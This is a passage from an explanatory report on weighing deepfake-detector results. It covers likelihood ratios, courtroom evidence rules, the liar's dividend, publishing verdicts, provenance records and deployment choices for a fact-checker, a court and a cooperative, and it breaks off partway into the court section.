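Many laboratories translate the likelihood ratio into words. On the ENFSI scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 gives "moderate support", so a flag from the detector in the worked example, with a ratio of 18, would give moderate support for the recording being a deepfake. Words are easier to read than a number, but a reader may not realise that an improbable proposition can remain improbable even with moderate support. It is safer to give the number as well.

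Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, argued in 2017 that a judge cannot simply adopt an examiner's likelihood ratio, because it depends on the examiner's choice of data and model, and another competent examiner might reach a different figure. A detector's ratio also depends on the data used to test it. The ratio of 18 came from one set of authentic recordings and one set of fakes, and it falls to 9 if the detector catches only 45% of the fakes in circulation. If the office tested 300 authentic recordings and 50 fakes, sampling error alone gives the ratio a 95% interval of about 11 to 30. Lund and Iyer's objection is a good reason to publish the test counts and describe the test files alongside the ratio, so that others can calculate their own.

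### The prosecutor's fallacy and "95% fake"

Suppose the landlord's lawyer argues that the detector flags only 5% of genuine recordings, so this one is 95% likely to be fake. The psychologists William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. The 5% is the probability that the detector flags a genuine recording, but the lawyer has treated it as the probability that a flagged recording is genuine.

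At the complaints office, 73% of flagged recordings are genuine. In the tenant's case, the probability that the voicemail is fake depends on what the judge believed before hearing about the detector. If the judge thought there was a 10% chance that it was fake, the flag raises that to 67%. The lawyer's 95% would be right only if the judge had thought the voicemail as likely to be fake as genuine.

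The tenant's lawyer could make the opposite mistake by pointing out that nearly three in four of the detector's flags at the complaints office are wrong, and asking the judge to ignore this one. That proportion comes from a month of incoming recordings, most of which nobody disputes. A flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 18 in court as in the office, and the judge should give it that weight whatever the starting odds.

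Some detectors make the first mistake more likely by displaying "95% fake". An office that copies this into a letter has committed the fallacy, because few readers will take the phrase to mean an uncalibrated score. The letter should state the verdict and explain the score separately, for example by reporting how many of the authentic test recordings scored as high or higher.

### Contextual bias and blind review

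PCAST warned that outside information about a case may influence examiners. In the best-known example, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint to the wrong man, who was detained. An international committee later found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error, meaning that examiners had tended to confirm a suspicion based on other grounds.

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, tested the effect of context in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case some years before, but said it was the notorious pair from the Madrid investigation. Three decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original match. Four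 of the five gave a different answer on the same prints, but five people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Dror and Greg Hampikian reported a similar finding with DNA in 2011. Two examiners who knew the background of a rape case had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect as a contributor to a mixed DNA sample. Of 17 other examiners who saw the data without that background, 12 excluded him, four found the sample inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion.

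A detector has an advantage over a human examiner because its score doesn't depend on the accusation that came with a file. But its operator has usually read the accusation, and may choose which 30 seconds of a recording to upload or whether to run the detector again. The operator also decides how seriously to take a score of 62%. An election officer who already believes a candidate's opponents are dishonest could make each of these choices differently without noticing.

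Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner looks at the disputed item first and writes down a conclusion, then receives further information one piece at a time in a fixed order. The examiner may change the conclusion but must record the change and the reason.

In an office with two people, one could receive the complaint and pass on only the file, its format and how it arrived. The other could listen to the file, write down an opinion, run the detector and write down the result before reading the complaint. Someone who works alone could save the file and run the detector before reading the complaint. Complete blinding is rarely possible because the examiner may well recognise the candidate's voice, and blinding the whole investigation would be undesirable because phoning the sender and finding the original recording require the context. But a fixed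 order at least keeps the context out of the technical result, so the person making the decision can count each piece of evidence once.

### What does not carry over to detectors

Error rates for firearms examiners change slowly because people keep the same training and habits for years, but a vendor can replace a detector's model overnight. By the time a case reaches court, the version that produced the flag may no longer exist, so neither side could run it again. Anyone who may later have to defend a result should keep the original file, the complete output, the date, and the detector version.

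Vendors also control the kind of information that PCAST expected forensic laboratories to share with other scientists, including the procedures, results and laboratory notes in each case. An office that rents a detector often can't find out why the tool flagged a file, and a lawyer can't cross-examine the software. A local test measures how often the tool is wrong but doesn't explain its errors.

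The greatest difference is that people keep making new kinds of fakes, so a detector's true-positive rate usually goes out of date faster than its false-positive rate. If the true-positive rate fell to 45%, a flag would still be useful evidence, but a clear result would divide the odds of a fake by less than two, instead of by about ten as it does now. An old test can therefore still support a cautious statement about a flag when it no longer supports a reassuring one about a clear result.

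Staff can test a detector on hundreds of recordings with a few hours of work, while a black-box study of human examiners takes months and depends on volunteers. An office therefore has less excuse than a firearms laboratory for not knowing its error rate.

### How US courts treat a detector's result

US courts apply different rules to two kinds of AI evidence. Reference cards for judges, described by Thomson Reuters, distinguish acknowledged AI evidence, which a party openly presents as the product of AI, from unacknowledged AI evidence, which a party presents as genuine. A detector's report is acknowledged AI evidence, while a suspected deepfake is unacknowledged AI evidence.

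If an expert witness relies on a detector, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. The expert must have used reliable principles and methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. PCAST's scientific versions of reliable methods and reliable application were foundational validity and validity as applied. Some state courts instead follow the older *Frye* standard, under which a method must have general acceptance in its field. Material from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describes two such state cases in which courts found no evidence of general acceptance for AI-generated evidence, though neither involved a deepfake detector. In *Puloka*, an expert had enhanced a video with AI, and in *Weber*, an expert had checked financial calculations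 with a chatbot.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for example when the landlord hands over a printout from a free website. The committee drafted Rule 707 to require the same proof of reliability in such cases as for an expert. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. A year later it held the rule back and rewrote it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Under the new version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

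The committee's proposed explanatory note says a court should usually consider, among other things, whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Few free detectors could meet these criteria for a compressed voicemail, and few tenants or landlords could pay for an expert. The rule would therefore keep most detector printouts out of small cases, which would usually be the right result given the error rates researchers have measured in free tools.

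The second way concerns the disputed recording itself. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that a recording is what the party claims. This rule rests on the assumption that judges and juries can tell genuine media from synthetic media. Three legal scholars question that assumption in an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The studies in which people did little better than chance support their doubts.

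The former federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman have proposed a stricter test, which NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) explains. A party challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had altered or fabricated it with AI. The court would then admit the recording only if its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect. The committee's working draft, Rule 901(c), has the same first step, but then requires the party offering the recording to prove that it is more likely than not authentic.

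Neither the committee's draft nor the accompanying note mentions detectors, so it is unclear whether a flag would be enough for the first step. If it were, the landlord could use a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 to shift the burden to the tenant whenever the judge already thought the chance of a fake was above about 5%. He could also try several tools until one flagged the voicemail. If ten independent tools each wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one flagged a genuine voicemail. A judge should therefore ask a party who presents a flag to list every tool they tried and the result from each.

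The second step would then be hard for the tenant. The committee expects that testimony from someone who knows the voice will not ordinarily be enough, because that person may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real voice. If the judge had started with a one in ten chance that the voicemail was fake, the odds after the flag would be two to one that it was fake. The tenant would need further evidence, such as the phone company's record of the call, that was more than twice as probable if the voicemail was genuine than if it was fake.

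The committee has not proposed adopting the draft, partly because courts have seen few such disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey leaves out deepfakes that nobody challenged, and it covers only federal judges, while disputes between tenants and landlords mostly go to state courts. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, according to the Starling Lab (2026).

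As of December 2026, neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, federal judges must evaluate detector printouts under the general rules.

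### Canada's approach

Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian litigators also expect more deepfake evidence and more accusations that real evidence is fake. The Canadian Judicial Council has responded with non-binding guidance for judges instead of a new rule. The guidance explains how existing principles apply, including authentication, chain of custody (the record of who has held the evidence) and cross-examination.

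The lawyer Lee (2026) reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the Council advises judges to decide claims of fakery from the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them just because the technology exists nor dismissing them. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

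The Cyberjustice Laboratory advises courts not to rely unduly on technical software alone, and to combine traditional ways of authenticating evidence with an understanding of what detectors can't guarantee. This suits a small court because it doesn't require a detector or an expert in every case. But it relies on the parties to bring other evidence, which is difficult for people who represent themselves and may not know what to request from the phone company.

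### A model report

A short report can meet most of these demands if it describes what the office did and keeps the result separate from the conclusion. Jia and colleagues recommend tying each claim to the part of the file that it concerns and allowing a decision to change when better evidence appears, so the report should also make clear how much of the recording the detector examined. For a flagged recording in the worked case, the complaints office could write:

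> On 4 December 2026 the office ran this whole recording once through Detector A, version 3.2, at the vendor's threshold, using the file as received through WhatsApp. The detector flagged it as "probably AI". In November the office tested the same version on 300 authentic recordings received the same way and on 50 known deepfakes, and the detector gave a verdict on every file. It wrongly flagged 15 authentic recordings (5%, 95% interval 2.8% to 8.1%) and correctly flagged 45 deepfakes (90%, 95% interval 78% to 97%). On these figures, a flag is about 18 times as likely for a deepfake like those tested as for an authentic recording, which is a reason to investigate further. The result does not give the probability that this recording is a deepfake, which also depends on the other evidence. It also does not show who made or altered the recording, whether anyone meant to deceive, or whether the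 events in it took place.

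## How detector results affect belief in authentic recordings

The complaints office's model report lists what a flag does not establish, but people whom a recording could harm won't quote that part. A candidate can publicise a flag on an authentic recording and leave out the error rates. If the detector does not flag the recording, the candidate can point out that detectors miss fakes. The office's results can therefore affect how much the public trusts authentic recordings, including some that the office never examined.

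### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, described two ways deepfakes could help someone escape blame for something they really did. One is to forge a recording that appears to contradict the accusation. This is risky, but less so when no reporters are involved and nobody else has the skill to expose the forgery, as in many disputes before a small court.

A person can also dismiss a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake, which takes no skill. The claim becomes more believable as people learn how convincing deepfakes can be, so the benefit to liars, known as the liar's dividend, grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. By this argument, an election office that raises awareness of deepfakes also helps any candidate who wants to deny an authentic recording.

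A false denial can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, points out that a commander who falsely claims that someone cloned his voice may still delay the proceedings, force an expensive dispute between experts and reduce the weight of the recording. At the complaints office, ten false denials a month would take 30 of the 120 staff hours if each took three hours to check.

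### Experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used four real scandals in which former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

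Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written and assigned at random. In four of the experiments, the politician either made no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

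After a text report, both claims increased support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician played on uncertainty and by 0.21 when he or she blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response were unwilling to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Even people who favoured the other party became somewhat more supportive.

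The claims mostly failed when participants had seen a video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and used a different pool of participants, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

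A newsroom with an authentic video therefore has a reason to publish the clip along with a description. The comparison between text and video isn't perfect, because the politician called the text report false but claimed the video was faked, which is a bolder lie. The experiments also didn't test audio alone, although audio makes up most of the cases that reach WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. They took place before most people could make a convincing video themselves, so viewers may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake.

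It's also unclear whether falsely calling a recording a deepfake works better than an ordinary lie. In one experiment, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did and 0.06 more than a simple denial, but the difference from a denial could be due to chance. The evidence on whether these claims reduce belief in the story is mixed. Only the last experiment, which asked more directly whether the politician had made the remark, found a clear effect. In it, 44% of people who saw no response believed the story, against 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. A single false claim did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response.

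Participants judged former politicians immediately after a single denial and never saw a detector's result. A politician might gain more from a denial by citing a detector that flagged the recording as fake, and might gain less if a newsroom reported that a detector had not flagged it. The experiments measured neither effect.

### Warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings make people doubt real videos. In their first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half of the 1,396 participants saw the real footage and half saw a deepfake version. Some in each group saw a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

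The warning didn't help people tell real videos from deepfakes. It raised belief that a video was fake by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale when the video was real, and by 0.5 points when it was a deepfake.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people saw a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to agree that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, although he had.

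The warning lowered viewers' threshold for calling a video fake but did not improve their ability to tell fake videos from real ones (d′ in signal detection theory). It made them more suspicious of both, which helps anyone who wants to deny that a real video is authentic.

The warning was alarming and appeared directly above the video. People usually hear about deepfakes in other settings, and the effect may fade before they see a disputed clip. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other kinds of information may not have the same effect. They also cite an earlier British experiment suggesting that deepfakes themselves leave people uncertain about what they have seen, even when they don't believe the content.

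Teaching people what to look for may help them recognise fakes without reducing their trust in authentic recordings. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans: written tips on common errors in fake images, the same tips with pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images. The lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points, and participants still trusted real images. Some earlier lessons that the paper cites made people worse at recognising real images, so an office should test its own material before using it. Tips about visible errors will also become less useful as generators stop making those errors.

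Worry about deepfakes doesn't always lead people to doubt recordings. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults. More than nine in ten were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust in information, but most still trusted audio and video online.

Labels on some items can also change how people judge unlabeled ones. Ternovski and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked headlines seem more accurate. If the same happens with recordings, an office that publishes only its flags could make every other recording seem more genuine, including deepfakes that its detector missed. Labels may also have little effect on the items that carry them. Geissler and colleagues point to evidence that AI-written text, fake news and manipulated photographs can still persuade people who have seen a label.

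### What a clear result can do for an authentic recording

Suppose a candidate calls an authentic recording a deepfake, and a voter thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The office runs the recording through the detector from the worked case, which classifies it as authentic. The voter should then put the chance that it is fake at 9.5%. If the detector caught only 50% of current deepfakes, the chance would be 34%, and the candidate could reasonably argue that the result is inconclusive. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would lower that 34% by less than one percentage point.

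The office may not know which situation it is in. Its test caught 45 of 50 known deepfakes, and given the interval around that rate, the voter's 9.5% could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. It could be even higher if the test left out a generator.

A loyal supporter of the candidate might start out 90% sure that the recording is fake. If the detector doesn't flag it, that should fall to 49% if the detector catches 90% of deepfakes, but only to 83% if it catches half. Either change depends on the supporter believing the office's figures, and someone who thinks the office favours the other side may not change their mind.

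The value of a detector's result also depends on how often people are lying when they call a recording fake. The table covers recordings that someone has publicly called fake and assumes a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Disputed recordings that are deepfakes | True-positive rate | Flags that are correct | Clear results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 66% |
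| 10% | 90% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% | 94% |

If nine in ten denials are lies, a third of the recordings that the better detector flags as fake are authentic. In each of those cases, the office's official finding would support the liar.

### Trying tools until one flags

Someone who wants to discredit an authentic recording can try several free detectors and publish only the results that call it fake. If six tools each wrongly flag 10% of authentic recordings and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given authentic recording is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

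A reader who sees one screenshot of a detector flagging a recording will probably assume that the person who shared it ran one test. If each tool catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 10% of authentic recordings, a flag from a single test has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a 50% chance of a fake to 90%. But if the person ran six tools whose errors are independent, at least one would flag almost every deepfake and 47% of authentic recordings. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2.1, which raises a 50% chance only to 68%.

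The other five results also matter. If the detectors' errors were independent, one flag and five clear results would be about 6,600 times as probable for an authentic recording as for a deepfake. An office shouldn't quote a figure like that, because several detectors may all miss a fake from the same new generator. But it can ask for the results that were left out, and a judge should too.

The liar is less likely to get a false flag if the tools tend to make the same mistakes. If all six always made the same mistakes, trying all of them would give the same 10% chance as trying one. Real tools' errors are probably partly correlated. Suppose that one authentic recording in ten is very noisy, and that each tool wrongly flags 55% of the noisy recordings and 5% of the others. Each tool still has an overall false-positive rate of 10%, but the chance of at least one flag is 34%, compared with 47%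 if the errors were independent.

Correlation between the tools' errors also makes it about 35 times as likely that at least four of the six will wrongly flag an authentic recording, raising the chance from about 0.1% to 4.4%. A false majority is more convincing than a single flag. On a noisy authentic recording, someone who tries all six tools will get at least one flag 99% of the time. A liar who has only a clean copy can make it noisier by compressing it.

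A poor copy also caused trouble in Myanmar in March 2021, soon after a military coup. The new rulers broadcast a video in which a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, described giving cash and gold to the deposed leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His voice sounded odd and his lips seemed out of sync with his words. People ran the video through an online detector, and screenshots showing that it had rated the video a deepfake with more than 90% confidence spread quickly.

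Sam Gregory of WITNESS described the case in *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) summarized. The specialists he consulted doubted that the video was a deepfake, though they weren't certain. Compression could explain the mouth movements, and reading a script under pressure might explain the voice.

The man in the video had not denied anything. The doubts came from members of the public, who had good reason to distrust the army, but the detector's incorrect result was bad evidence for their suspicion. If the detector had correctly labelled the video authentic, that would have caused a different problem, since many people would have taken the label to mean that the confession was true. A newsroom reporting such a result has to explain that genuine footage of a prisoner's confession doesn't show that he spoke freely.

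Conflicting results can be as damaging as a wrong one. In the Mexican case mentioned earlier, the disputed photograph appeared to show then-president Andrés Manuel López Obrador posing with the drug trafficker El Chapo. anlen reports that the contradictory results from public detectors increased confusion and mistrust. People could choose the result that supported their existing opinion of the president.

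### Two denials and how people answered them

A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana called a real video of his own speech a deepfake. The footage, shot from several angles, showed him making controversial promises in front of a large crowd and beside a sign language interpreter. In June 2025, anlen considered such a scene almost impossible to fake with AI.

That argument gets weaker every year as generators improve, so separate recordings from several people who attended are a stronger answer. Voters can also check those recordings without trusting a detector.

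A case from Sudan is a rough test of the claim that such denials generally succeed. On 16 July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol posted on X that a leaked recording of him and two other political figures was AI-generated. He argued that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Later investigations found that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under his post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement, 2.9% expressed uncertainty and 1.9% expressed belief.

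The most common reason commenters gave for believing the recording was real was that AI could not have made it (35.2% of the reasons Mohamed documented). They pointed to its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local jargon. Other reasons included demands that the alleged speaker take responsibility for his words (23.4%) and his bad reputation (16.4%). None of these reasons depended on a detector, and the argument that AI could not have made the recording would be much weaker today.

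The denial failed with the people who replied to it, which counts against the idea that denials usually work. This is still consistent with the American experiments, because a denial can win over a few people even when most readers reject it. Schiff and colleagues compared the effect of a false claim with that of no response, and the comments don't show how Ardol would have fared if he had stayed silent.

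The comments are also weak evidence about the wider public. People who comment on a politician's post often have strong feelings about him, and sorting by likes favours the popular view. Mohamed removed comments with profanity, which may have excluded some of the angriest replies. The labels covered trust in the whole post, so they don't show what each person thought of the recording itself.

A second post in the same study suggests that the 91.4% may reflect distrust of the source. In March 2024, a news presenter shared an AI-generated recording of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, head of the Sudanese army, and 82.1% of 106 comments also expressed distrust of that post. Only 10.3% of the reasons given mentioned AI, while 37% concerned distrust of the source. The commenters were mostly right both times, but people who simply reject claims from those they dislike would have produced much the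 same figures. Many more people might have believed a denial like Ardol's if it had come from a popular politician.

### Publishing a verdict or keeping quiet

When someone has publicly called a recording fake, an office has to weigh the benefit of defending an authentic recording against the harm of vouching for a deepfake. Suppose the recording was equally likely to be authentic or fake before the test. Under the earlier rule for publishing disputed clips, the office should then publish an "authentic" result only if vouching for a deepfake is less than 9.5 times as bad as leaving an authentic recording undefended. If the detector catches only half of current deepfakes, that limit falls to 1.9. An editor who thinks vouching for a fake is five times as bad should publish the result only if the detector catches most current fakes.

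Publishing a detector's verdict builds the most trust when the office has recently tested the tool on similar material and evidence from outside the file supports the result. The announcement should present the outside evidence first. If that evidence already settles the question, as several independent films of a rally might, the detector's result can be a minor supporting point. A verdict published without such evidence is easier to attack, because the candidate's supporters need only cite one famous detector error.

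The explanation also has to reach people who can't check the voice or picture themselves. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, asked 80 people to judge 30 clips each. Hearing participants wrongly called 11.2% of authentic clips fake, compared with 29.7% for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. Advice to "listen to his accent" will not help many deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Phone records, a dated original file and a written account of the checks would be more useful to them and to most other readers.

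If nobody has questioned a recording, the office should usually say nothing about whether it is AI-generated. A note that the detector found "no sign of AI" may create doubt among viewers, as the warnings did in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues. A short routine note is milder than those warnings, so its effect may be smaller, but the office has little to gain from the risk. Staff can keep the result on file in case someone later disputes the recording.

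Silence is riskier once the dispute is public. People will run free detectors themselves, as they did in Myanmar, and the first screenshot of a high-confidence result may shape opinion before the office has finished its checks. Meanwhile, the office can announce that it is checking the recording, say when it will make its next statement, and ask anyone who was present for copies.

An "inconclusive" result is better than a verdict when the tools disagree or nobody has tested them on that type of file. For the leaked walkie-talkie audio from Sudan, anlen judged that giving no answer was better than giving a bad one. But a politician can present "inconclusive" as "experts can't confirm that it's me". The office can make this harder by explaining why the result is inconclusive, for example that the tool has never been tested on radio transmissions. It should also report what its other checks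 found, such as whether people who know the voice recognised it.

### When a published verdict is wrong

Fact-checks can undo some of the damage from false denials. When Schiff and colleagues added a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim in one of their experiments, the gain in support almost disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so this was not a demanding test. In an experiment with 2,085 people, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), fake videos of scandals substantially harmed politicians' reputations, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm.

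Both experiments tested corrections of someone else's falsehood. An office that withdraws its own verdict has a harder task, because the person who benefited from the verdict has no reason to mention the withdrawal, and the next person to deny an authentic recording can cite the mistake as proof that the office's detector is unreliable.

A case from Pennsylvania shows how an official mistake can persist after it is corrected. In 2021, police accused a woman of making a deepfake video of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. The arresting officer later said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and prosecutors eventually admitted that they could not prove the claim. The Washington Post's headline about that admission, cited in Ternovski and colleagues' paper, still called her the "deepfake cheerleader mom".

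Corrections also get separated from the files they concern. In March 2024, somebody in Sudan made an AI recording of the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Mohamed reports that the recording had carried a statement that it was AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic and national television helped to spread it. Vendors' corrections have the same weakness. Google's update to its SynthID checker could not reach everyone who had already seen a wrong label on a politician's picture.

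An office that has published a wrong verdict should send the correction to everyone who received or quoted the original, and replace the old notice instead of adding a new one elsewhere. The correction should open with the current finding ("this recording is authentic"), because some readers will see only the first line. It should also explain what caused the error and list any other recordings the same fault may have affected.

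These mistakes will happen often enough to plan for. If an office publishes verdicts on 100 disputed recordings a year and half of them are deepfakes, the detector in the worked example will be wrong about seven or eight times. If its true-positive rate falls to 50%, it will be wrong about 27 times, and about 25 of those errors will be deepfakes it failed to flag.

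## Deciding whether to deploy: three institutions compared

The same detector can help one institution and harm another, because their base rates, error costs and alternatives differ. Three invented institutions illustrate this. A fact-checking group examines one disputed clip at a time. A district court hears claims that an opponent's recording is fabricated. A savings cooperative takes payment requests by phone and video. Each could use no detector, use one only for triage (choosing which items staff check), disclose its result alongside other evidence, or act on the result alone.

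The table compares these options. "No detector" means the institution relies on its best alternative: source tracing for the group, orders for phone records and original devices for the court, and callbacks for the cooperative. Lower figures are better.

| | Fact-checking group | District court | Savings cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 disputed clips a month | 30 disputed recordings a year | 100,000 payment requests a year |
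| Deepfakes among them | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| Staff time available | 60 hours a month | 60 hours a year | 500 hours a year |
| Measure | Monthly cost, counting an unresolved clip as 1 | Wrong decisions a year | Losses and callback costs a year |
| No detector | 8 | 0.6 | $92,000 |
| Detector for triage only | 8 | 1.9 | $76,000 |
| Result stated with other evidence | 5.9 | 0.6 | $76,000 |
| Result acted on alone | 30 | 3 | $465,000 |

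### The fact-checking group

Tracing a clip takes about three hours. Staff look for the earliest upload, ask whoever filmed the clip for the original file and compare the clip with other footage. The group's 60 hours are therefore enough to trace all 20 clips. Suppose tracing settles 12 of them and the group publishes the other eight as unresolved. The group considers a wrong verdict 20 times as bad as an unresolved clip, so it publishes a verdict only when it is at least 95% sure.

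*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) gives three examples of well-known political deepfakes exposed by source tracing. Users and journalists identified a video that "resurrected" the Indonesian dictator Suharto. Fact-checkers used context to flag a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka. Reporters, and law enforcement using subpoenas, traced a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. These cases drew unusual attention, so a small group will probably settle a smaller share of obscure clips.

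Triage adds nothing here, because the staff already have time to trace every clip. Acting on the detector alone would free all 60 hours, but the detector from the worked case would produce about three wrong verdicts every two months, an error cost of 30 units a month.

The group's best option is to state the detector's result alongside other evidence. Suppose tracing has turned up a clue for four of the eight unresolved clips, such as a first uploader who has posted fakes before, and that such clues are right five times out of six. The clue alone makes the group 83% sure. The detector alone makes it just under 95% sure after a flag and 90% sure after a clear result. If the two agree, the group is at least 98% sure and can publish, provided the clue comes from outside the file. This settles about three more clips a month, with a wrong verdict about once every 20 months.

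This advantage is small. If the detector caught only half of current deepfakes, a clear result with a matching clue would leave the group about 90% sure, which is not sure enough to publish, and the monthly cost would rise from 5.9 to 7.5. Acting on the detector alone would be the better choice only if a wrong verdict were no more than about three times as bad as an unresolved clip.

### Original files and signed records

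An original file may contain a signed record of its history. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator records how it made or changed the file and adds a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone alters the record.

A valid signature supports only a narrow conclusion. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, points out that the standard makes only two security claims: a checker can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file.

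Few files that reach a small office will carry such a record. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checks images on news websites for these records. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had one in mid-2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which makes cameras. Thirteen records were valid, one had expired, and one no longer matched its image, which usually happens when a website recompresses a picture.

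People are less likely to learn anything from a file's record after the file has been shared. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts in October 2025. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that by March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

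Some of these failures happened because platforms didn't read a record, rather than because they deleted it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's more complex ones, while LinkedIn read both but missed the simpler tag that Meta uses. So a fact-checker should request the original file through a channel that doesn't recompress it and check it directly instead of relying on a platform's label.

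If 0.22% of authentic news pictures carry a provenance record, the lack of one raises the odds that a picture is fake by at most about 0.2%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues more generally that a missing record is suspicious only when people sign nearly everything, synthetic or not.

That could change. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Young and colleagues describe a California law that will require large platforms to keep such records from January 2027, where technically feasible.

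Records can also endanger sources. In an August 2026 Techdirt article, Masnick retells a WITNESS scenario in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. She was asked for her name, email address and country when she installed her editing software, and the record the software attaches might identify her. A newsroom should keep the original safe and check what the record contains before publishing a copy.

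### The district court

Each year the court hears 30 disputes in which one party says the other's recording is a deepfake, and in three of them it is. The court considers it equally bad to rely on a fake and to reject a genuine recording. A forger may have practised on the same detector, so the court should assume that it catches only 45% of fakes, as in the earlier example of altered fakes. The detector still wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings.

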